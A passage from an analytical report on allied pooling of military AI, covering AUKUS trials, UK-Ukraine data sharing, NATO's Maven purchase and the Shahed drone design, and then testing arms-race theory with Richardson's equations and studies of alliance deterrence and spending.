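The same kind of industrial problem that the British census found in the 1990s ended work on the joint aircraft. A German official told AFP that work would continue on the "nervous system" that links aircraft, drones and other equipment.

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan is still going, and in July 2026 the three countries gave their companies a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). But the British money had arrived only on the day the project was due to run out of cash, according to *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026). *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future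 warplane* (Chavez, 2026) mentioned reports that costs had tripled. By the end of November Japan was considering cutting its contribution to hold down the cost of its next five-year defence plan, according to *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a Greek article that cites the newspaper Sankei Shimbun.

GCAP's managers have tried to avoid the Eurofighter's problems. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the programme is meant to run much faster and to fix its requirements as late as possible, and cautioned against comparing its costs directly with those of earlier joint aircraft. The chief executive of Edgewing, the joint company that leads the work, says that it could take in more industrial partners without undue delay, though an Aviation Week headline reads *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter*.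 It will not be clear for years whether the new approach is faster. So far the programme has had trouble getting all three governments to find the money at the same time, which is an old problem.

### Which delays apply to software

Some of these delays come from manufacturing, and software mostly avoids them. An extra copy of a target-recognition program costs almost nothing, so a partner that wants it on 5 ships instead of 28 doesn't raise the price for the others, whereas Germany raised its partners' price for COBRA by ordering fewer. Software doesn't need several assembly lines either. If a partner leaves, the others can keep using and improving the code, provided the original agreement gives them that right, but they lose the partner's money, engineers and future data.

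Partners can also agree on a design more quickly for software than for hardware. Shipbuilders have to settle a ship's size before they cut the steel, but partners can field an early version of a program and revise it. They can share training data while each builds its own model. However, the national versions may diverge. According to the National Audit Office, only 30 per cent of modifications to the Tornado aircraft were common to all three partner air forces. If AI models diverge as much, each country will have to pay for most of its own updates and tests.

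Agreeing on approvals and budgets is no easier for software, and frequent updates could make it harder. If every new version needed a contract that took up to two years to negotiate, like those for the Eurofighter, the model would be out of date before anyone installed it. Partners could avoid this by agreeing on a budget for several years and letting one office release updates without asking each government. But Heuninckx found that governments have been reluctant to delegate such power to the organisations that run their joint programmes.

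Work-share rules may fit AI particularly badly. Italy can build the left wing of a Eurofighter and Spain the right one, but four national companies cannot split the training of a single model in a comparable way. The partners could instead divide up data preparation, testing and computer hardware, or balance the work across several programmes as OCCAR does.

Finally, delays to a new aircraft also delay the software that depends on it. Matthews and Al-Saadi describe plans for a virtual co-pilot in Tempest, the British-led project that became part of GCAP. Designers intended to build Tempest around its software, partly to reduce delays. That could make later upgrades quicker, but the co-pilot will not enter service before the aircraft unless the partners also install it in planes they already fly.

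## Military AI projects shared among partner states

Partner states have shared enough military AI since 2021 to test premise A1, that pooling makes partners advance faster, with evidence from AI itself. Australia, Britain and the United States develop and test algorithms together. Ukraine is letting Britain train AI models on images from its war with Russia. NATO bought finished American software, and Russia builds drones to an Iranian design. The last two cases are technology sharing, not pooling, because the systems already existed, but they are still useful evidence of how long a partner takes to put someone else's work into service.

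### Algorithms and trials under AUKUS

AUKUS dates from September 2021. Pillar I is meant to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which will take decades. The governments promised quicker results from Pillar II.

According to the Australian Department of Defence, in October 2024 operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. In 2025, personnel in Australia operated an extra-large underwater vehicle that was in Britain (Royal Navy, *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead*, 2026).

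Much of the work in such a trial goes into the software that connects the operator to the vehicle. Suppose each of the three countries has one control system and ten types of vehicle, and each control system works only with its own country's vehicles. Each country needs 20 translation programs to control the foreign vehicles, or 60 in total. If the countries agree on a common set of commands, they need only one program for each vehicle type and each control system, or 33 in total. The Royal Navy lists a shared approach to command software and a common baseline for autonomy among the partners' aims for 2026. Reaching these agreements delays the first project but speeds up later ones.

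Remote control of an ally's vehicles is also an awkward test of A1, because a country working alone would have no reason to develop it. There is therefore no national schedule to compare with the joint one.

The submarine-detection algorithms are a better test, because any of the three navies might have built them for itself. The partners first used them on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft during the Talisman Sabre exercise in July 2025. Crews otherwise study the sounds from the sonobuoys themselves. The department says the algorithms help crews locate and identify submarines faster than they could alone, but it does not say how much faster, or how often the algorithms mistake something else for a submarine. Pooling recordings of foreign submarines could help because they are scarce, and three navies should have more of them, from more kinds of water, than one.

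It is unclear whether the algorithms have reached ordinary squadrons. The department mentions only the exercise. In a 2025 review of Pillar II, the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, described a joint algorithm for the P-8 as fielded but did not say who was using it.

The other AI projects remain in trials. At Talisman Sabre the partners also used autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing, with simulated strikes. In March 2026 they flew uncrewed aircraft over Salisbury Plain in England and exchanged sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. In July 2026 they tested undersea vehicles off Hawaii.

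In late 2025, a series of trials on Australia's east coast brought together more than 200 military personnel, scientists and company staff to test about 30 new capabilities. The companies adapted their equipment during the trials, but an ordinary ship's crew would have to operate it without their help.

### Export controls among allies

Export control laws require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can slow joint work even between close allies, and they are especially troublesome for AI because developers improve a model in repeated rounds.

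Suppose an Australian crew records a submarine that the AI model missed. An American company needs the recording to retrain the model, and must then send the new version back to Australia. If retraining takes one month and each transfer needs a licence that takes two months, a round lasts five months, so the partners can improve the model about twice a year instead of every month, as they could without the licences.

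The AUKUS countries now allow much of their defence trade with one another without licences, but exclude some technologies. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) records that ministers agreed in May 2026 to narrow the list of exclusions. How much this helps AI projects depends on what is on the list and how quickly it shrinks.

The United States Studies Centre's 2025 review criticised officials for presenting these legal reforms as major progress, since the reforms don't themselves give troops anything to use. This is fair, but the partners only have to make the reforms once. A second project can use the licence-free rules from its first day, so pooling will probably become faster than the early years of AUKUS suggest.

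### The criticism of Pillar II and the governments' reply

The same review called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem" because the governments had picked technologies first and then looked for military uses for them. They began with four priorities, including AI and autonomy, and expanded the list to eight in 2022. Pillar II had little dedicated money, and the governments took three years to decide that each country would fund the work through its existing programmes. Australia created an agency with more than 550 employees for the submarines, while Britain replaced its entire Pillar II team and lost much of what the old team had learned. The centre acknowledged that serious work might be going on in secret.

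Most of these problems have little to do with AI. The European weapons programmes of the 1990s also lost time while governments looked for money, although those partners knew which weapon they wanted.

The centre was somewhat more positive by January 2026. Its *Impact and effort* (2026) credited the partners with progress on export controls, procurement rules and joint trials, and noted a large demonstration project was reportedly imminent. The paper recommended that they choose AI that was already close to ready, such as swarms of cheap drones or software for supplying forces under attack.

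The AUKUS governments announced their first signature project on 30 May 2026, 56 months after the partnership began. Each navy will keep its own uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the partners will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads that fit all three fleets. The Australian Department of Defence says the project reflects the partnership's "maturity and momentum". Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, stressed that all three countries were paying for it (*Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, Australian Department of Defence, 2026). John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, said the partners were "stepping on the accelerator" (*Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*, UK Government, 2026).

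This partly meets the criticism, since the partners now have one project with a purpose and a date. They should also find it easier to agree on payloads than on a vehicle, because no country has to give up its own design. Britain expects the first payloads to enter service in 2027, which would be 7 to 19 months after the announcement. That is so soon that the partners are probably adapting existing payloads, as the centre had recommended. If so, the project will be better evidence about fielding time than about research. The governments have not said how much AI the payloads will contain.

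Published funding for these shared projects is still modest compared with funding for the AUKUS submarines. Four companies shared £3 million in the 2025 AUKUS Maritime Innovation Challenge, a competition for technology to command undersea systems. Australia's initial payments for its new submarine yard came to A$3.9 billion.

### Battlefield data from Ukraine

To train a model to recognise tanks, people first draw a box around each tank in a set of video frames and label it. The model predicts what is in each frame, and the training program adjusts it so that its next prediction is closer to the label. After enough examples, it can detect tanks in frames that nobody has labelled.

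An image-recognition model trained on photographs from peacetime exercises tends to do badly on things those photographs rarely show, such as a tank hidden under nets and branches and filmed by a cheap drone at night through smoke. An army can stage some of these scenes, but it can't easily guess how an enemy will disguise its vehicles next month.

Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*. Most of them come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. That averages a few hundred frames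 per flight at most, so the collection should be fairly varied, whereas 5 million consecutive frames from one camera would be only about 56 hours of video, much of it nearly identical.

The ministry used the data to train a detection system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams each month. The ministry says the system detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but gives no rate of false alarms. The system would be much less useful if it also flagged many civilian vehicles as targets.

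Models trained on the data also guide drones. In one common use, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In another, the drone enters an assigned area and searches for a target by itself. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* reports that dozens of AI systems are already in use at the front, including some that navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Ukraine had AI in the field before its agreement with Britain, so that initial deployment did not result from the agreement.

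### What Britain and Ukraine exchange

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The partnership is set to make Britain the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026).

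Britain's commitment is much vaguer, because it is hard to say how much help from universities would fulfil it, whereas it is easy to check whether a British company has access to the data. The governments do plan to develop models together, give each other secure access to data and computing power, and test the results jointly. Universities are to work on autonomy, cyber security and synthetic data (artificial examples that could supplement the real ones).

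The *Joint Declaration of Intent* (UK Government, 2026) is not legally binding. It leaves each country in control of its own data and keeps national export controls in force, so the two countries have no equivalent of the AUKUS licence-free trade. They can share the results with other allies only if both agree. They also decided to begin with pilot projects and work out further arrangements over the following months, which lets scientists start before the governments have agreed on everything.

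Ukraine's platform also lets outsiders train models without direct access to its most sensitive databases. A British company could therefore obtain a trained model without getting a copy of the images. Because the enemy's equipment and tactics change, the company would have to keep returning for new training, which would leave Ukraine with some bargaining power.

The first pilot turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that could warn a base of intruders. In August the British government said it was about to install the system at a defence site. It said the project uses Ukrainian data but did not specify which data, and it is unclear how pictures of tanks would help a cable detect footsteps. A second pilot explores low-power chips for future drones and robots.

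Neither pilot tests whether Ukraine's images help Britain find targets sooner. Three days after the signing, a defence source told the military publication Janes that Britain was only considering using the data for target identification and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If Britain goes ahead, the first effect will be on diffusion speed, because Britain will be learning to do something Ukraine already does. The frontier will advance only if British researchers train better models than Ukraine's engineers could, or get them to run on cheaper drones.

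### Finished software: NATO and Maven

The Maven Smart System combines data from many military systems on one screen and uses AI to help staff find targets, follow a battle and plan. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Google was the first main contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The American company Palantir now makes the system, and in 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for a prototype, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

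NATO signed a contract for its own version of Palantir's AI warfighting system on 25 March 2025. The purchase took six months from when NATO set out its requirements, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from NCIA, the NATO agency that bought it. An analyst at the British defence institute RUSI called this speed "insane by defence standards" in *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025).

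NATO bought Palantir's Maven quickly, largely because it skipped the usual steps. A representative of NATO's supreme headquarters said in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) that NATO invited no competing bids and that nine member countries were already using Maven. The members did not have to negotiate a design or divide the work among their national industries. Some of them now worry about depending on an American supplier.

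The contract was only the start. The RUSI analyst pointed out that military software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and the six months cover only the buying. NATO's timetable looked like this:

| Date | Step | Months since NATO stated its need |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | NATO states what it needs | 0 |
| March 2025 | NATO signs the contract | 6 |
| May 2025 | Expected first use at the supreme headquarters | 8 |
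| August 2025 | Staff at NATO's exercise centre in Norway begin training | 11 |
| March 2026 | Two headquarters have the system | 18 |
| June 2026 | System meets all of the military command's requirements | 21 |

Twenty-one months is still quick for a classified system in an alliance of 32 countries. David, the American colonel who directs NATO's Maven task force, says his team of eight connected 15 other systems to Maven in under a year and got approval to run it on NATO's secure network in less than six months. Users also built their own applications in it. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that David put their number at more than 50 for 2025 alone. A little earlier, though, David had told AFCEA's conference that there were fewer than 50.

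Not everyone had the Maven Smart System when it reached full capability in June. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) describes that milestone as preparing the way for further installation at subordinate headquarters. All of these users are headquarters staff, not ships' crews or infantry.

Buyers of military AI software also have to learn how to use it. NATO had bought much the same Maven software that American forces use, but it lacked their years of practice with it. In March 2026, a year after the contract, the deputy commander of one NATO headquarters said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", as quoted in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May* (Rozouvan, 2026). That month, American forces were using Maven in a war with Iran, where it had reportedly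 helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

NATO's purchase of its own version of Project Maven did not speed up development at the frontier, since the United States already had the capability, but it greatly shortened the wait for other members. NATO got its version about eight years after the Pentagon began the project, and the United States had done and paid for most of the work in between.

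### Designs: the Shahed and the Octopus

Russia first used Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones against Ukraine in September 2022. During 2023 it began assembling its own version, the Geran-2, at a plant in Tatarstan, at first from Iranian kits and later with more and more Russian parts. Buying the design, kits and training let Russia start production within months, without first having to develop a cheap drone that could fly more than a thousand kilometres.

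The original Shahed used little or no AI. It flew to coordinates its crew entered before launch, using satellite navigation and motion sensors, so Ukraine could send some off course by jamming or faking satellite signals. Russia responded with antennas that are harder to jam, and some drones carried mobile-phone modems that could send back their position. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists reported finding a camera and a small Nvidia computer for processing images in the wreckage of some drones. A drone with this equipment could in principle recognise landmarks or targets when satellite signals fail, but wreckage alone doesn't show how well this worked.

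Iran probably saved Russia time on the airframe and the factory, while most of the computing came later. A country that has a design and its own production line can change the guidance whenever it likes. A customer using finished software such as Maven can add applications but depends on the supplier to change the core program.

Russia has kept changing the drone. By August 2026 it was using jet-powered versions called Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5, and Ukraine said it had developed a jet-powered interceptor to catch them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026*. Iran's contribution to these later models is hard to separate from Russia's.

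Ukraine has also shared a weapon design, licensing Britain to produce the Octopus, a drone that intercepts other drones. The Ukrainian president's office presents this as an example of how to expand production of battle-proven weapons. Britain, like Russia with the Shahed, gets a weapon that others have already tested in war. But Britain has less reason to rush than Russia because it isn't fighting a war.

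### Two commitments without results

In his first speech to the United Nations, in September 2026, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on military AI and autonomy (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). It brings together the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to work on systems that both countries' forces can use together, partly to protect sea lanes, airspace and critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The two countries already work on AI and autonomy through AUKUS, so it may be hard to tell which partnership produced a given result.

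Britain and Germany have not gone as far. They plan to develop military AI together, but officials and companies will not meet to shape the plan until spring 2027, and the two governments had named no systems or budgets when Euronews published *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026). Both partnerships are evidence that governments believe in pooling their work on military AI, but it is too early to tell from them whether pooling works.

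### Comparing the fielding times

The table gives the most comparable dates for each kind of sharing.

| What partners shared | Clock starts | First use by the partner | Months | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS submarine algorithms | AUKUS founded, September 2021 | Exercise, July 2025 | 46 | Unclear outside exercises |
| Ukrainian combat data | UK-Ukraine declaration, August 2026 | No reported use for finding targets | n/a | n/a |
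| Maven software | NATO states its need, about September 2024 | Supreme headquarters, expected May 2025 | 8 | Headquarters staff |
| Shahed design | Russia first uses imported drones, September 2022 | Russian assembly begins, 2023 | 4 to 15 | Russian units at war |

Partner states moved fastest where someone had already finished the product. This doesn't mean that buying creates new capabilities faster than joint research, because someone has to do the research before there is anything to buy.

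The cases also had different starting points, which makes their speeds harder to compare. The AUKUS timeline starts from a political announcement, but the scientists may have begun work on the algorithms much later or built on earlier national research. Russia was losing drones and using up missiles in a major war, which gave it a reason to hurry that NATO's headquarters lacked. Governments also publicise their successes and keep some projects secret, so the four cases are not a fair sample of military AI cooperation.

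A fair test of whether pooling speeds up development would need a similar country that began work on the same capability at about the same time but without partners. None of the four cases has one. If Australia working alone would have taken six years to put submarine-detection algorithms on a P-8A, pooling saved it 26 months, but if it would have taken three years, pooling delayed it by 10 months. The governments have published nothing that rules out either possibility.

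Maven comes closest to allowing a comparison, between NATO and the US Marine Corps. In September 2025, six months after NATO bought the system, the Marine Corps signed a contract that gave all Marines access to it, including those in tactical units, according to *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025). NATO was still installing it at headquarters the following year. The comparison is limited because having access doesn't mean the Marines used the system, and because they belong to the country that developed it.

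Poland may offer a better comparison. It signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). If Polish units are using it within a year, that may be because a national purchase is faster than one by the whole alliance, or just because NATO had already solved problems that Poland would have faced.

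## How rival states respond to an alliance's advances

In most of the examples so far, C has not reacted to the partnership between A and B. According to premise A2, C would notice the alliance's progress and respond, and according to A3, its response would raise the overall pace and the danger. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, began developing the best-known model of this back-and-forth during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on the model.

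### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the alliance's level of arms and *y* be C's. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each level changes over time *t*:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each side's reaction to the other's arms. The more arms C has, the faster the alliance arms, and the more the alliance has, the faster C arms. The terms −*ax* and −*by* slow each side down as its own arsenal grows, because a large arsenal is exhausting and expensive to maintain. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a side to arm even if its rival has no arms.

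The two sides settle where neither level is changing. Setting both rates to zero gives:

- *x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*)
- *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

If *k* and *l* are 0.5 and the other four numbers are 1, both sides settle at 1.5/0.75 = 2.

Suppose pooling makes arms cheaper for the alliance, so that *a* falls to 0.8. If C did nothing, the alliance's arsenal would grow from 2 to 2.5. But C responds by building up to 2.25, the alliance builds more in turn, and the increases get smaller until the alliance settles at about 2.73 and C at about 2.36. C ends up with 18 per cent more arms than before, although its own costs and grievances haven't changed.

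One extra unit of arms for the alliance leads C to add *l*/*b* units, and each of those leads the alliance to add *k*/*a*, so a full round multiplies the original increase by *kl*/*ab*. The increases die out if this ratio is less than 1; otherwise, both arsenals grow without limit.

In the example, the settling point disappears once *a* falls to 0.25, a cut of three quarters. Pooling is unlikely to save that much. By the square-root rule for joint weapons programmes, even four partners would each save only half. But if the two sides are much more nervous, with *k* and *l* at 0.9, they initially settle at 10 each, and cutting *a* to 0.8 removes the settling point. A saving that would add only a little to the arsenals of calm rivals can therefore start an endless build-up between nervous ones.

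Cooperation can also change *k* and *l*. If an agreement between the rivals makes each react less to the other, so that both numbers fall to 0.3, the two sides settle at about 1.43. An alliance might affect its own members similarly, since they may feel less need to match C once they can count on each other's help.

| | Alliance settles at | C settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 2 |
| Pooling makes the alliance's arms cheaper (*a* = 0.8) | 2.73 | 2.36 |
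| Pooling also reassures the alliance (*a* = 0.8, *k* = 0.3) | 2 | 2 |
| The rivals agree to react less (*k* = *l* = 0.3) | 1.43 | 1.43 |

In the third row, the reassurance exactly cancels the effect of cheaper arms, and C has no reason to build more. So even in this simple model, A2 depends on how the partners use what they save.

### What the equations leave out

Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include no strategy, so the rival state, C, responds only to arms the alliance already has and does not react on the day pooling begins. A real government might anticipate a joint project and start on a countermeasure years in advance, or decide that no countermeasure is worth the money.

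The equations also don't specify what *x* and *y* measure. The variables could be budgets, numbers of warships or missile accuracy. If *x* is the number of drones, a drone that can recognise a ship counts the same as one that can't.

The biggest gap for the acceleration argument is that *x* is an amount of arms, and a state can have many more drones without inventing a better one. We could instead let *x* be yearly spending on research. A higher settling point would then mean faster but steady progress on both sides. Progress would keep accelerating only if there were no settling point.

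It isn't clear that pooling would lower *a*. Smith points out that *a* could represent the burden of arming, the speed at which a state moves towards the level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. Sharing costs lightens the burden, but joint programmes also have more committees, which add inertia. If the added inertia outweighs the savings and *a* rises to 1.25, the alliance settles at 1.5 and C at 1.75, both lower than without the partnership.

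A third rival can destabilize an arms race that would be stable between any two. For example, if the United States, China and Russia each had a cost term of 1 and reacted to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, arms levels would stabilize between any two of them alone, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. They would not stabilize with all three, because each state's combined reaction to the other two would be 1.2, which exceeds its cost term.

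Software also complicates Richardson's model, because the model's cost term grows with the arsenal, while extra copies of a program are almost free. Smith describes work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on weapons with such increasing returns. Rivals' arsenals can then settle at any of several levels, and arms control might move them from a high level to a low one. The weaker side also has a reason to choose a different technology. C might answer a swarm of drones with jammers, and a researcher who counted only drones would conclude that C had not responded.

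### Effort when one side is ahead

In Richardson's model, states react to how many arms the other side has, but states competing to invent a weapon may care more about who is ahead. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, modelled how a country's research effort depends on its position in such a race. In the model, countries tend to spend most when they are level. If one is ahead, it outspends the other, and both increase their effort when the follower catches up.

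To see why, suppose the alliance and a rival state, C, are competing for a weapon worth 1 to whichever side gets it first and nothing to the other. In each round, a side's chance of being the first to complete its next step equals its share of total spending. If both sides are one step from finishing, each spends 0.25 and expects a net gain of 0.25.

Now suppose C needs two steps and the alliance needs one. If the alliance completes its step first, it wins outright. If C completes a step first, it only draws level, which is worth 0.25 to each side. So the alliance has 0.75 at stake in this round and C has 0.25. The alliance spends about 0.14 and C about 0.05, which makes total spending less than 40 per cent of what it was when they were level.

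This complicates A2. When countries that are already ahead pool their efforts and widen their lead, the rival may be discouraged, and the leaders can then relax a little too. When countries that are behind pool theirs, they may catch up and make everyone work harder. To predict how China would respond to a joint project, we would need to know who was ahead in that technology and who each side believed was ahead.

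A rival's response also depends on how much it stands to lose. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal if it had worked. A state facing such a loss may not ease off when it falls behind. In the numerical example, if the outcome matters three times as much to C as to the alliance, C spends 1.8 times as much as the alliance even when it is a step behind.

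An AI system that located missile submarines could be a similar threat, but one that ordered spare parts more cheaply would not be, even if it saved the alliance more money.

### Tests on real rivals

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as it does in the model when there is no settling point. But the budgets of two countries that ignored each other could also grow exponentially, for example because each had a powerful arms industry or because both were reacting to a third country.

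Later researchers estimated the equations directly, usually by checking whether one country's spending in a given year helped predict its rival's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find little evidence of the stable reactions Richardson described. India and Pakistan were one of the better-fitting pairs from 1962 to 1997, when their military spending followed an action-reaction process fairly well. The relationship seemed to break down after that, at about the time both countries went nuclear.

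The weak results don't show that states ignore their rivals, because they are sensitive to the researcher's choice of arms measure, time lag and exchange rate. Any of these choices can make a test fail, and a test can also succeed because the researcher tried many combinations and kept the one that worked. The record does suggest that researchers can't use a reaction coefficient from one pair of countries to forecast how another will respond to allied AI.

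### Alliances and rivals' budgets

A more direct test of A2 is whether a country's rival spends more on its military when the country has a strong ally. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, did this test for US allies from 1960 to 2010, leaving out the major powers. They measured military spending as a share of GDP and scored US support for each country based on troop deployments, joint exercises, arms transfers, nuclear deployments, leaders' visits and public statements.

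In 2,990 yearly observations of countries with rivals, a defence pact with the United States made no statistically significant difference to the rival's military spending when the country had little other support. When a pact came with strong support, the rival spent less than the rivals of countries with similar support but no pact. By the paper's coefficients, the difference is about 1.6 per cent of GDP at a high level of support, which only a tenth of the countries in the main sample exceeded. This is a large effect, since many countries spend only 2 or 3 per cent of GDP on their armed forces.

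DiGiuseppe and Shea conclude that the rivals were deterred and so had less reason to arm. But the same coefficients imply that, among countries that already had a pact, each extra point of support went with higher spending by the rival, by about 0.7 per cent of GDP. The United States probably sends most support to the allies in most danger, whose rivals are already arming. This problem, which DiGiuseppe and Shea acknowledge when they discuss the allies' own budgets, makes both comparisons hard to interpret. The study still counts against a simple version of A2 in which any alliance makes the other side arm.

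The allies themselves also spent about 0.9 per cent of GDP less when they had both a pact and strong support. This resembles the third row of the table, where reassurance offsets cheaper arms, but it may not apply to great powers. Diehl (1994), in *Substitutes or Complements*, studied rivalries between major powers and found that alliances were, if anything, associated with slightly larger increases in those powers' own military spending. The link was clearest for defence pacts with many members, largely because after 1945 the major powers took on small allies that left them to pay. But non-aggression pacts replaced arms increases when military budgets were already high and rising, which modestly supports the restraint argument.

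None of these studies measured joint weapons research. The joint exercises in DiGiuseppe and Shea's score are the closest thing to an AUKUS trial, and they mainly show that an ally is willing to fight. A pooled AI project might also give the partners a new capability, which could alarm a rival even if it found the ally's show of willingness reassuringly familiar.

### Deterrence and provocation

How much a state spends on arms depends partly on how likely it thinks war is. *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) covers 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. It estimates that a country's military spending rose by about 3 per cent when its predicted chance of a deadly clash with another state rose by one percentage point. So if an alliance makes conflict less likely, its rival may spend less even though the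 alliance is stronger.

Political scientists disagree about whether alliances make conflict less likely. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, found that a promise to defend a country lowers the chance that another state will start a military dispute with it, while a promise to help a country attack makes a dispute more likely. Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers later challenged the finding on defence pacts, arguing that these pacts provoke conflict. In reply, Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, showed that the deterrent effect survives many of the critics' changes to the research design.

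Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, re-analysed the data used by both sides of the debate and found some evidence for each. Alliances seemed to provoke only where the rivals had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter where they had such a history. One possible reason is that a long-standing rival learns little about its opponents' intentions from an alliance. If so, AUKUS should be less provocative than a similar partnership between countries that had never taken sides against China. But AUKUS is a technology partnership between countries that were already close allies, so it may not fit either of Morrow's groups.

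Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that alliances deter challenges better if their members coordinate more in peacetime, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). But the coordination itself might not be what deters, because allies who coordinate a lot may simply be more committed to each other.

An alliance's advances can also deter a rival while prompting it to arm. If the alliance's new drones persuade C not to attack this year, C may still spend the next five years finding a way to defeat them. The same case would count as successful deterrence in a study of disputes and as an arms build-up in a study of budgets.

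### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace had defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more roughly comparable countries, driven by competition between them. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 or 25. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to qualify as an arms race.

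The conclusion was reasonable for military budgets as a whole. If AI is 0.7 per cent of a budget, doubling AI spending in a year raises the total by only 0.7 per cent. But for the same reason, military AI could never pass the test while it was small, no matter how fast it grew. Whether there is a race within AI depends on how fast AI spending grows, which can't be calculated from a single year's share of the budget.

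Looking only at total defence spending can miss most of the technological competition. Koubi reports that from 1981 to 1987 the American defence budget rose by 38 per cent after inflation, while military research and development doubled. The whole budget therefore grew by about 5.6 per cent a year, barely above normal by Wallace's standard, while research and development grew by about 12 per cent a year, fast enough to count as an arms race.

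We can apply the same standard to AI. Starting from $5 billion in 2020, growth of 10 per cent a year would bring American spending to about $8.9 billion in 2026 and $9.7 billion in 2027. Growth of 25 per cent would bring it to about $19 billion and $24 billion. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, which would be growth of about 18 per cent a year. Real growth in AI spending could be well below that, because the request is not adjusted for inflation and includes the price of drones and boats, while the 2020 estimate covered research and development. The request is still only about 1.3 per cent of a budget of roughly $1 trillion.

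Total military spending may now look more like an arms race than it did when Scharre wrote. President Trump proposed a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50 per cent more than in 2026. If Congress approved it, the United States would easily pass Wallace's threshold for that year. But Wallace counted an arms race only when at least two countries accelerated their spending together, and China's announced military budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year, though China may spend more than it announces. Most of the American increase would also pay for things other than AI, such as ships, missiles and salaries.

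Military budgets also leave out much of the investment that benefits military AI. Scharre noted that most investment in AI is private, and argued that counting it would weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race, since little of the money goes into weapons. Most of these investors don't intend to fund weapons, but an army that buys a system built on a commercial model benefits from their investment without paying for most of it. Its capabilities can therefore improve much faster than its budget grows.

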